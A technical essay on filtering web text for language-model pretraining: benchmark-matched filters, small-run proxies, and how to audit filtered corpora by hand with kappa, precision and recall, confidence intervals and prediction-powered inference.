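The paper claims that filtered web text can beat the good set even when the good set is large enough to train on. In this experiment, the good set was itself the top 20% of the web corpus, chosen by a classifier trained on instruction data. A second classifier then used this 20% as its good examples, and the team kept the top 1% of its ranking. The model trained on the 1% scored 53.8%, and the one trained on the 20% scored 50.1%. Both sets came from the same crawl, so the result mainly shows that a second, much stricter round of filtering helped.

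The paper also proposes a test of quality that doesn't depend on benchmarks. One dataset counts as cleaner than another if a model trained on the first predicts the second better than a model trained on the second does. When the researchers scrambled a growing share of the documents in a dataset, the less scrambled versions usually passed this test against the more scrambled ones. The classifier's selections showed no such order. The researchers conclude that the classifier's score mostly measures style and subject matter that happen to suit the benchmarks.

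### How far this applies to rater scores

The derivation doesn't apply to a rater, because a rater's score doesn't depend on how common each kind of document is. If the amount of news in a crawl doubles, a reference-set classifier trained on the new crawl will halve the ratio for every news article, but a rater will give each article the same score as before.

A student classifier inherits this advantage. Suppose that a rater labels a random sample "yes" or "no", and a student learns to tell the two groups apart. By Bayes' rule, the ratio it learns is

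$$\frac{p_{\text{yes}}(x)}{p_{\text{no}}(x)}=\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid x)}{P(\text{no}\mid x)}\times\frac{P(\text{no})}{P(\text{yes})}$$

The last factor is the same for every document, so the student ranks documents by the odds that the rater would accept them. News articles appear in both groups, so being common doesn't count against them. This advantage can disappear if a developer uses the rater only to pick good examples, then trains a classifier to tell them from random, unlabelled web text. That classifier learns how much more common a document is among the good examples than on the web as a whole. If both samples come from the same crawl, it still ranks documents by how likely the rater is to accept them. If the good examples come from elsewhere, as some did for *MiniCPM4*, the original problem returns.

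The wider finding probably does carry over, because any strict filter narrows the mix of text, and a narrower mix can raise test scores while making the model worse at predicting other text, as FineWeb-Edu's filter did. No one has yet tested whether a stricter threshold on a rater's score would also make a model worse at predicting pages that the rater scores highly. A developer could find out by holding back a varied set of pages that people scored 4 or 5, and measuring the model's perplexity on each type of page as the threshold rises. If perplexity rises for some types, the student is probably giving higher scores to one kind of good page than to others.

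### Filters that resemble the tests

A filter can win a training comparison by choosing text that resembles the tests. The ranking method in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* is designed to do this. Researchers at Apple used it to rank text by its resemblance to practice questions from ten standard benchmarks, first one benchmark at a time and then all together. These are some of the results for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 140 billion tokens.

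| Pages chosen to resemble | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 56.9 |
| All ten tests | 59.9 | 48.9 | 62.3 |

A developer who used only HellaSwag would have chosen the filter that left the model barely better than guessing on MMLU. Using ten tests reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In training runs of 1.4 trillion tokens, data from the filter aimed at all ten tests gave an average score of 66.5 on them, compared with 64.8 for data from DCLM's classifier. On 39 other tests, DCLM's classifier did better, with an average of 46.3 compared with 44.2.

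A developer can also fit a filter to the benchmarks unintentionally, though more slowly, by trying many rubrics and thresholds and keeping the one with the best benchmark average. DCLM's good examples were chosen through this kind of trial and error. FineWeb-Edu's school-level rubric also suits ARC's science questions, so its large gain on ARC comes partly from that match. This is fine if the developer wants a model that knows school science, but the gain is little evidence of how well the model would follow a conversation.

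Copied test questions in the training data are a different problem and seem to matter less. When the DCLM team removed passages that overlapped with MMLU questions and retrained a model, its MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. The better protection against fitting the filter to the tests is to set some tests aside until the filter is final, including tests of abilities that the rubric doesn't mention.

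### Small runs and large ones

Developers choose filters with small models and then train large ones, so they need the filters to rank the same at both sizes. In an early comparison of ten methods of preparing data, the DCLM team found a correlation of 0.84 between results at 400 million parameters and at 7 billion, and 0.98 between results at 3 billion and at 7 billion. But when the methods range from very good to very bad, the correlation can be high even if results from small models don't show which of the best two is better.

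Magnusson and colleagues measured how often small training runs identify the better of two corpora. Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the corpus that was better at a billion parameters about 80% of the time. Extrapolating from several model sizes did no better for the same amount of computation. Small runs are least reliable when the two corpora give nearly equal results, which is likely when they come from two thresholds for the same classifier.

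They also found that predictions improve when a small model is scored on the probability it gives the right answer instead of on accuracy. A small model often gets a question wrong while giving the right answer more probability than before, and accuracy doesn't measure that change. Scoring by probability made several benchmarks more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the larger model's computation. Some tests, such as SocialIQA, remained hard to predict at any size.

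When models are trained with the same settings on every corpus, the choice of settings can change which corpus produces the better model. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 125 million parameters on DCLM and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. DCLM produced the better model at one learning rate, which sets how far the model's parameters move at each step, but the stricter version did so at a slightly higher rate. In practice, a team would tune the learning rate for whichever corpus it chose.

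A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. For one training step with learning rate $\eta$, the change in a model's loss on the test text is roughly $-a\eta+b\eta^2$, where $a$ measures how well the training text points the model in the right direction and $b$ measures the harm from stepping too far. Suppose corpus A has $a=1$ and $b=30$, and corpus B has $a=0.8$ and $b=10$. A lowers the loss more at $\eta=0.001$ (by 0.00097, against 0.00079 for B), but B lowers it more at $\eta=0.02$ (by 0.012, against 0.008 for A).

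Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The Spearman correlation between the small models' ranking of 23 corpora and that of larger, tuned models was below 0.75 at the usual rates and above 0.92 at the low ones. This is useful for comparing filters, but at a low rate the comparison mostly measures how closely the training text matches the test text. A developer who uses it with a narrow test set will again favor filters that keep text resembling the tests. Each model in the study also trained on its data only once, so the results can't guide the choice of a threshold so strict that the full run has to repeat text.

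None of these studies trained models at close to the scale of a leading model. The largest runs in *DataDecide* took about $6\times10^{20}$ operations. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the largest current training runs take about $5\times10^{26}$, roughly 800,000 times as many. Looser filters tend to do better in larger runs, and a developer can look for early signs of this by comparing the filters at three or more sizes. If a strict filter's lead over a looser one shrinks from 3 points to 2 and then to 1, the looser one is probably the better choice for the full run, even though it scored lower at every size tested.

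## Reading samples by hand after filtering

People have to read some of the documents, because a training comparison doesn't show which ones the filter misjudged or why. A few hundred, chosen at random from both the kept and the discarded documents, are enough to estimate precision to within about three percentage points and recall more roughly.

### What the automatic checks miss

An F1 score for a student classifier usually measures agreement with another model. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish filter built with three models. A large model scored about 6,000 documents from 0 to 5, a BERT model learned to imitate those scores, and a fastText classifier learned from about 480,000 of the BERT model's decisions. The fastText classifier agreed with the BERT model on 94.4% of a new batch. But the BERT model had matched the large model's exact score only 70.7% of the time, and neither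 figure measures how often a Turkish reader would agree with any of the three models. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.77 for a Portuguese classifier, which also measures agreement with a model, GPT-4o.

Asking a second model to check the first takes little work, but the two may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common. Filtering differs from these questions, though, because a decision to keep or discard a document has only one wrong answer.

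Another of their experiments is closer to scoring documents. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared the ratings with a person's. The errors of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure is probably too high, because any mistake in the human rating counts as an error by both models.

Voting among models doesn't remove errors they share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer didn't always win the vote.

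Reading can also catch junk that is too rare to move a benchmark average. Suppose one kept page in 500 is a machine-written product review with invented test results. A filtered corpus of a billion pages would contain two million of them. Someone who reads 400 kept pages has a 55% chance of finding at least one, which they can then use to search for the rest.

### What published audits have found

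*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), the best-known audit of web corpora, predates filtering with a rater. It covered 205 corpora, each in a single language or language pair. Its 51 volunteers sorted up to 100 lines from each corpus into categories such as correct text, boilerplate, wrong language and strings that weren't language. In 87 of the corpora, fewer than half the sampled lines were usable, and in 15, none were correct. Much of the text labelled as Hawaiian in one collection was Twi, a language of Ghana.

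Small languages still have this problem. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026) used the same categories for Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland. A native speaker read 100 examples from each corpus. Only 12% of the sample from HPLT 3.0, a large multilingual web corpus, was correct, and many of the other texts were in related languages such as Romansh and Piedmontese. The sample from CulturaX, another corpus, was 93% boilerplate, almost all of it short, bot-written Wikipedia articles about towns and stations.

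*HPLT 3.0* (2025) had also reported an inspection of its corpus, in which native or fluent speakers read between 50 and 1,000 random documents in each of 23 languages. They found few documents in the wrong language, except in Bosnian and Asturian. Both audits can be right, because good results in some languages do not imply good results in others.

In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) found a much larger fault in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, the multilingual successor to FineWeb, even though it had already gone through several filters. They had a language-model agent search the 26.5 million Slovak documents for suspicious groups and write a rule to select each group. A native speaker then labelled a sample from each group without knowing where the documents came from.

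The largest group was a machine-generated content farm of 1.4 million pages. It made up 5.3% of the documents and 12.3% of the words, and in one crawl from 2023 it reached 38.7% of the documents. The language filter scored the pages as Slovak, and none had enough near-copies to stand out as duplicates. The reader judged 14 of 19 pages from the farm defective, compared with 2 of 25 random documents.

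These audits cover corpora built mainly with language identification and hand-written rules. Published audits of rater-filtered corpora are much harder to find. For *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, people labelled 100 Arabic texts as good or bad from an overall impression of clarity, and the team used the labels to test its fastText classifiers. But the team filtered the final corpus with a different classifier, trained on a Qwen model's scores, and that classifier's reported F1 score of 0.48 measures agreement with Qwen. The 100-page check by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tests a rater, but the pages were not a random sample, so the result can't be used as an error rate for a corpus. Developers who filter with a rater therefore have to measure their own error rates, and have few published figures to compare them with.

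### Writing the criteria and drawing the samples

The readers need written criteria that match the filter's rubric. If the rubric selects for pages that teach school subjects, the filter should reject a hotel review, however well written. The criteria should lead to one decision, keep or discard, and include rules for common difficult cases. For example, Signoroni and Rychlý counted the first copy of a bot-written template as correct and later copies as boilerplate. Without that rule, two readers could follow the instructions and label the same page differently.

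Labelling rules won't cover every difficult case. Šuppa and colleagues clarified partway through labelling that a fluent page counts as junk if it exists only to place links or keywords. The reader had already given 117 of the final 255 labels by then, and checked those labels instead of judging the documents again. A practice round on 30 or 40 documents that don't count towards the results should expose most gaps in the rules.

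Readers should also note why a document fails, using a short list of reasons such as "no real content", "off the subject", "false", "mostly menus", "damaged text" and "spam". For good documents that the filter discarded, they can note the subject and format. These notes help people fix the filter, but they are less reliable than the readers' judgments of whether a document is good. Kreutzer and colleagues compared labels from readers who knew a language with labels from readers who didn't. For one collection, the two groups agreed on 79% of labels if the only question was whether the text was correct, but on 66% if there were six categories.

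The developer then draws three random samples.

- Kept documents show the filter's precision.
- Discarded documents are needed to estimate recall.
- Documents with scores close to the threshold show whether it is in the right place.

Many audits cover only the first of these. For *RSI-Prime* (2026), two people reviewed 400 random records of decisions in a dataset and accepted at least 97.5% of them on each of three questions. As the paper points out, this can't show how many decisions were missing from the dataset. Another shortcut is to read the extremes, as Turki and colleagues did with the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring documents for each of their classifiers. This is a quick way to see what kinds of documents a classifier scores high and low. But those documents are the easiest to classify, so a filter can do very well on them and still do badly near the threshold.

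Someone other than the readers should shuffle the samples together and remove the scores, the web addresses and any sign of whether the filter kept each document. A reader who knows the filter discarded a document is likely to look harder for faults. The readers should see the whole text in the form the model will train on. Many student classifiers read only the first 512 tokens, so an audit can catch faults that appear after that point.

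### Measuring whether two readers agree

Two readers should label each document independently. The share they agree on can be misleading, because readers who call nearly everything good will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, and Essential AI used a variant of it to compare raters. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two readers label 400 kept documents like this:

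| | Second reader: good | Second reader: bad |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: good | 356 | 6 |
| First reader: bad | 8 | 30 |

The two readers agree on 386 documents, or 96.5%. The first reader calls 9.5% of all the documents bad and the second 9%, so chance agreement is $0.095\times0.09+0.905\times0.91=0.832$. Kappa is $(0.965-0.832)/(1-0.832)$, or 0.79. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement, but notes that many texts set the minimum at 0.80.

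Now suppose they label 400 discarded documents. Both call the same 4 good, each calls another 4 good that the other rejects, and both reject the remaining 388. They agree on 98% of the documents, more than before, but kappa falls to 0.49. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts agreed on 92.6% of labels but had a kappa of only 0.067, because nearly all the labels were "correct".

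That paper also reports an adjusted kappa. For two labels it is $2P_o-1$, where $P_o$ is the share of documents on which the readers agree, so it doesn't depend on how common each label is. For the discarded documents in the example it would be 0.96, which makes the agreement look better than it is, because the readers agreed on only 4 of the 12 documents that either of them called good, and recall depends on those 12. Publishing the four counts is safest, since anyone can calculate either measure from them.

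The readers then discuss the documents they disagreed on, or a third person decides. Suppose the final count is 36 bad documents among the 400 kept and 8 good documents among the 400 discarded.

### From the samples to precision and recall

If the filter keeps 8% of the corpus, the developer can weight the two results by the size of the group each sample came from.

| Group | Share of corpus | Result from 400 documents | Good documents, as a share of the corpus |
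|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 8% | 36 bad (9%) | 8% × 91% = 7.28% |
| Discarded | 92% | 8 good (2%) | 92% × 2% = 1.84% |

Precision is 91%, and recall is

$$\frac{7.28}{7.28+1.84}=80\%$$

Only 2% of the discarded documents are good, but the filter discards 11.5 times as many documents as it keeps, so it loses a fifth of all the good documents.

The share of discarded documents that are good is easy to confuse with the false negative rate, which is the share of good documents that the filter discards. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reports the first as the second for a filter that selected research papers. The researchers read 50 rejected papers, found 3 that the filter should have accepted, and gave the false negative rate as about 6%. If the accepted papers were all correct, the true rate was about 5%. The difference was small because the filter had accepted slightly more papers than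 it rejected. In the example above, the two figures are much further apart, at 2% and 20%.

Each result also needs a range, because another sample would have given a different number. For a share $p$ in a sample of $n$ documents, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which puts the share of bad documents among the kept ones between about 6% and 12%. The formula is less reliable for rare findings, so for the 8 good documents it is better to use an exact interval, which most statistical software can calculate. That runs from 0.9% to 3.9%. If 0.9% of the discarded documents are good, recall is 90%, and if 3.9% are good, it is 67%. So the audit supports a recall of roughly 67% to 90%, and quoting 80% alone would suggest far more precision than it has.

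The width of the interval depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the corpus size, so a sample of 400 is about as informative for a billion documents as for a million. Halving the width takes about four times as much reading. If the developer read 1,600 discarded documents and again found 2% of them good, the range for recall would narrow to between 74% and 85%.

A sample with no errors still leaves room for some. If a share $p$ of documents are errors, the chance of finding none in $n$ documents is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

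$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. If none of 400 discarded documents were good, up to 0.75% of all the discarded ones could still be, and recall could be as low as 91%. With only 50 documents, the limit rises to 6%, and recall could be as low as 57%.

A sample small enough to read by hand is very unlikely to include the rarest documents. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents for pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps web crawlers in a maze of machine-generated nonsense. It found one, which FineWeb's language filter had scored as English with 98.5% confidence. A random sample of 400 documents would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of including that page. Searching for a known pattern is the only practical way to find such pages.

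### Weighting the borderline documents

The borderline sample can make the estimate of recall more precise, but only with the right weights. Suppose documents that scored just below the threshold make up 10% of the corpus, and the other discarded documents make up 82%. The readers label 200 from each group and find 28 good ones (14%) in the first and 1 (0.5%) in the second. Good discarded documents then make up

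$$10\%\times14\%+82\%\times0.5\%=1.81\%$$

of the corpus, and recall is again 80%. For the same amount of reading, the standard error of the 1.81% is about a quarter lower than with a single sample of 400 discarded documents.

Combining the two groups without weights would give 29 good documents out of 400, or 7.3%, and a recall of 52%. This would give too much weight to borderline documents, which make up half the sample but only about a ninth of the discarded documents.

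The choice of weights also depends on whether the developer wants to know about a typical language or a typical line. When Kreutzer and colleagues gave every audited language equal weight, 72% of the lines from mC4, a multilingual web corpus, were correct. When they weighted each language by its size, the figure was 93%, because nearly all the lines in the largest languages were correct. A developer should also calculate results by length, since models train on tokens. The Slovak content farm's share of the words was more than twice its share of the documents.

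### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

A model can label tens of thousands of documents in the time it takes people to read a few hundred. Prediction-powered inference combines the two kinds of label. People label a small random sample, and the model labels both that sample and a much larger one. The developer uses the small sample to estimate how far off the model's labels are on average, then corrects the result from the larger sample by that amount. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed that this method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model's accuracy.

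*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate as

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j=1}^{U} g_j+\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}(z_i-\lambda g_i)$$

where $z_i$ is the human label for document $i$ (1 for bad, 0 for good), $g$ is the model's label, $L$ is the number of documents that people labelled, $U$ is the number that only the model labelled, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the model's labels get.

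People called 36 of the 400 kept documents bad. Suppose a model calls 48 of the 400 bad, including 30 of those 36, and also calls 11% of 40,000 other kept documents bad. On the 400, the model's rate is 12% and the human rate is 9%, so the model is three points too high. With $\lambda=1$, the estimate is $11\%-3\%=8\%$. Its confidence interval is ±2.4 points, compared with ±2.8 points for the human labels alone.

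A poor model adds noise, which can make the interval wider than with human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) warns of this and describes how to choose $\lambda$ to prevent it. At $\lambda=0$, the estimate uses only the human labels. The best value in this example is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 8.4%, plus or minus 2.0 points. People would have to read about 750 documents to get an interval that narrow without the model.

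The human-labelled documents have to be a random sample from the same population as the others. If they came from last year's crawl, for instance, the correction could be wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that copes better with such changes and that researchers first used for medical screening tests. If the model calls a share $\hat p$ of the documents bad, and correctly identifies a share $q_1$ of the bad documents and $q_0$ of the good ones, the true share of bad documents is

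$$\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

In the example, $q_1$ is 30/36 and $q_0$ is 346/364, which gives 7.7%. This estimate stays accurate if bad documents become more or less common, provided that the model detects them as reliably as before. It could be less reliable at detecting a new type of spam.

Whichever formula the developer uses, they need separate human labels for the kept and discarded documents, because the model may make different mistakes on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives similar advice about correcting a judge's scores for different models. It also recommends stating how many human labels went into the correction and which sources of random variation the interval covers.

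The corrections for recall rest on only 8 good documents among the 400 discarded ones. A better plan is to have the model sort a large sample of discarded documents into "probably good" and "probably bad". People then read some of each, and the developer weights the results as in the borderline example.

### Matching the repair to the mistake

For each misjudged document, the developer should first get the rater's score. The rater has probably never scored it, because the student classifier made the filtering decision. The developer can then usually find the likely cause by comparing the rater's score with the classifier's and looking for patterns across the misjudged documents.

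| What the audit shows | What to repair |
|---|---|
| The rater scores the document correctly but the student doesn't | Have the rater label more documents of that kind, and retrain the student |
| The rater ignores a clear criterion | Change the prompt or the rater, and test the new one against human labels |
| The rater follows the criteria, but the developer doesn't want the result | Rewrite the rubric |
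| Most mistakes are close to the threshold | Move the threshold, or have a stronger rater reread that range |
| Many bad documents come from one website or template | Write a rule that removes them |
| Good text is full of menus, or has lost its formulas | Extract the text again before scoring |
| One subject or format loses most of its good documents | Give it a separate threshold, or add a classifier with different examples |

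Rules are the cheapest of these repairs to run. Šuppa and colleagues turned each of the agent's findings into a rule that uses only stored information such as web addresses. Running all the rules on the 26.5 million documents takes 0.7 seconds, while labeling every document with a language model would cost between $12,000 and $90,000. One rule, however, would have discarded mostly good text. The agent had identified a group of pages as machine-translated spam, but the human reader found only 1 of 14 defective.

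A repair can cause new errors. *SHELF* (2026), a set of test documents for library cataloguing, used a check for documents that gave away their own catalogue labels. The first version flagged 15% to 20% of the documents, mostly by mistake, because ordinary phrases could trigger it. A narrower version flagged 2.48%. When Kreutzer and colleagues used a better language filter to clean up noisy corpora, the median share of correct sentences rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but recall fell by 77.5%.

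After repairing the filter, the developer needs to audit a fresh sample, because the documents that guided the repair will make the filter look better than it is. Those documents are still worth keeping as a test for later versions.

### When readers disagree

Careful readers can still disagree widely. In the HPLT inspection, one Czech reader marked 34% of texts as unnatural and another marked 1%. The team blames the gap on a vague definition and a subjective question. An average of the two figures would reflect neither reader's standard, so a developer who gets results like these should rewrite the criteria and start the reading again.

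Smaller disagreements limit how precise the audit can be. In the worked example, the readers disagreed about 8 discarded documents and eventually called 4 of them good. Recall would have been 89% if they had called none of them good and 73% if they had called all of them good. That range belongs in the results, next to the one for sampling error.

An audit that leaves out ambiguous documents would miss many of those that the filter is most likely to get wrong. Leaving them out makes sense for a test set, however. For *MUCH* (2025), a set of claims for testing whether software can detect false statements by models, researchers removed the samples on which two models disagreed, and kappa between the human annotators rose from 0.797 to 0.922.

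Comparing a reader's labels with a model's can help show whether the reader misunderstood the task. *Auto-Features* (2026), which presents a dataset of car adverts, compared the labels from 44 annotator accounts with a model's. Two accounts had kappas of 0.03 and 0.23, while kappa between people was 0.64, and a manual check confirmed that both had misread the task. The paper replaced their labels with the model's. In a filter audit, another person should read those documents instead, because the human labels are used to check the models.

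### What the reading costs

In the worked example, two people each read the same 800 documents, which makes 1,600 readings. At two minutes per document, each reader needs about 27 hours. At $40 an hour, the reading costs about $2,100 in total, a sixth of the cost of comparing eight filters with three small training runs each. Reading takes much longer in an unfamiliar language. Kreutzer and colleagues report that a native speaker could check 100 well-formed English sentences in under two minutes, while someone unfamiliar with a language could need two hours.

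The amount of reading rises with the number of separate results that the developer wants. Reading 400 kept documents in each of 40 subjects comes to 16,000 documents. The developer can read fewer by starting with 50 per subject, which is enough to reveal a subject where a fifth of the documents are bad, and then reading more only where the first results look poor.

A targeted sample can also find more faults for the same effort. Šuppa and colleagues gave a model 300 documents with low language-identification scores, without letting it search the corpus. The model proposed four rules that the human labels supported, more than any single run of the agent did, at less than half the cost. However, a sample like this can't show how common the problems are in the whole corpus.

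### Whether good-looking documents are useful

An audit can't replace a training comparison, because readers judge whether documents meet the criteria, not what a model will learn from them. A filter can therefore pass an audit and still produce a poor training set. In the DCLM study, how closely a filter agreed with people was a poor guide to how well models trained on its output performed.

Still, human judgments of quality are somewhat informative about usefulness. For 21 languages, Kreutzer and colleagues compared their audit with the performance of a translation model trained on two of the audited collections and similar data. Translation quality had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct sentences and 0.66 with the amount of data. It had a correlation of 0.73 with the product of the share and the amount, which estimates the number of correct sentences. The link is probably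 weaker for educational value, which is harder to judge than whether a line is in the wrong language.

HPLT 3.0 ranked Spanish documents by an automatic quality score and trained models on text from the top, the bottom and the whole range. Models trained on the bottom did clearly worse, but those trained on the top did not clearly improve on those trained on the whole range. If the same holds for human judgments, an audit will be most useful for finding documents to remove.

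### How much of the reading a model can take over

Models already match people closely on some labelling tasks. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, a model agreed with experts on 95.7% of labels, more often than the experts agreed with each other. But most of the labels were "correct", so a program that always answered "correct" would also have agreed with the experts often.

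Checking even a small sample by hand can show which model to trust. In *UPRPRC*, Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked three models whether paragraphs from United Nations documents matched their translations. ChatGLM3's labels implied that 99% of the documents had no errors, and GPT-4's implied 94%. When people checked 100 pairs, they found that each model had accepted two mismatched pairs, but GPT-4 had also rejected five good ones. The models' labels alone could not have shown that the strictest model was the least accurate on this sample.

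People should label documents before they see the model's labels, or they may just accept the model's. Šuppa and colleagues had a model summarise the human labels for each group of documents and propose a verdict. They acknowledge that the annotator accepted these verdicts without considering each one separately. They later had to correct two verdicts because the summaries were missing some labels.

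With prediction-powered inference, a developer can gradually hand over the reading to a model. If the model disagreed with people on only 1% of kept documents, about 50 human labels could in theory give as narrow an interval as 400 would without the model. But 50 labels are too few to show that the model is that accurate. By the rule of three, a sample of 50 with no disagreements is consistent with a disagreement rate as high as 6%. To show that the rate is below 1%, people would have to read about 300 documents without disagreeing with the model once. They would also have to repeat the check whenever the model, the rubric or the mix of documents changed.
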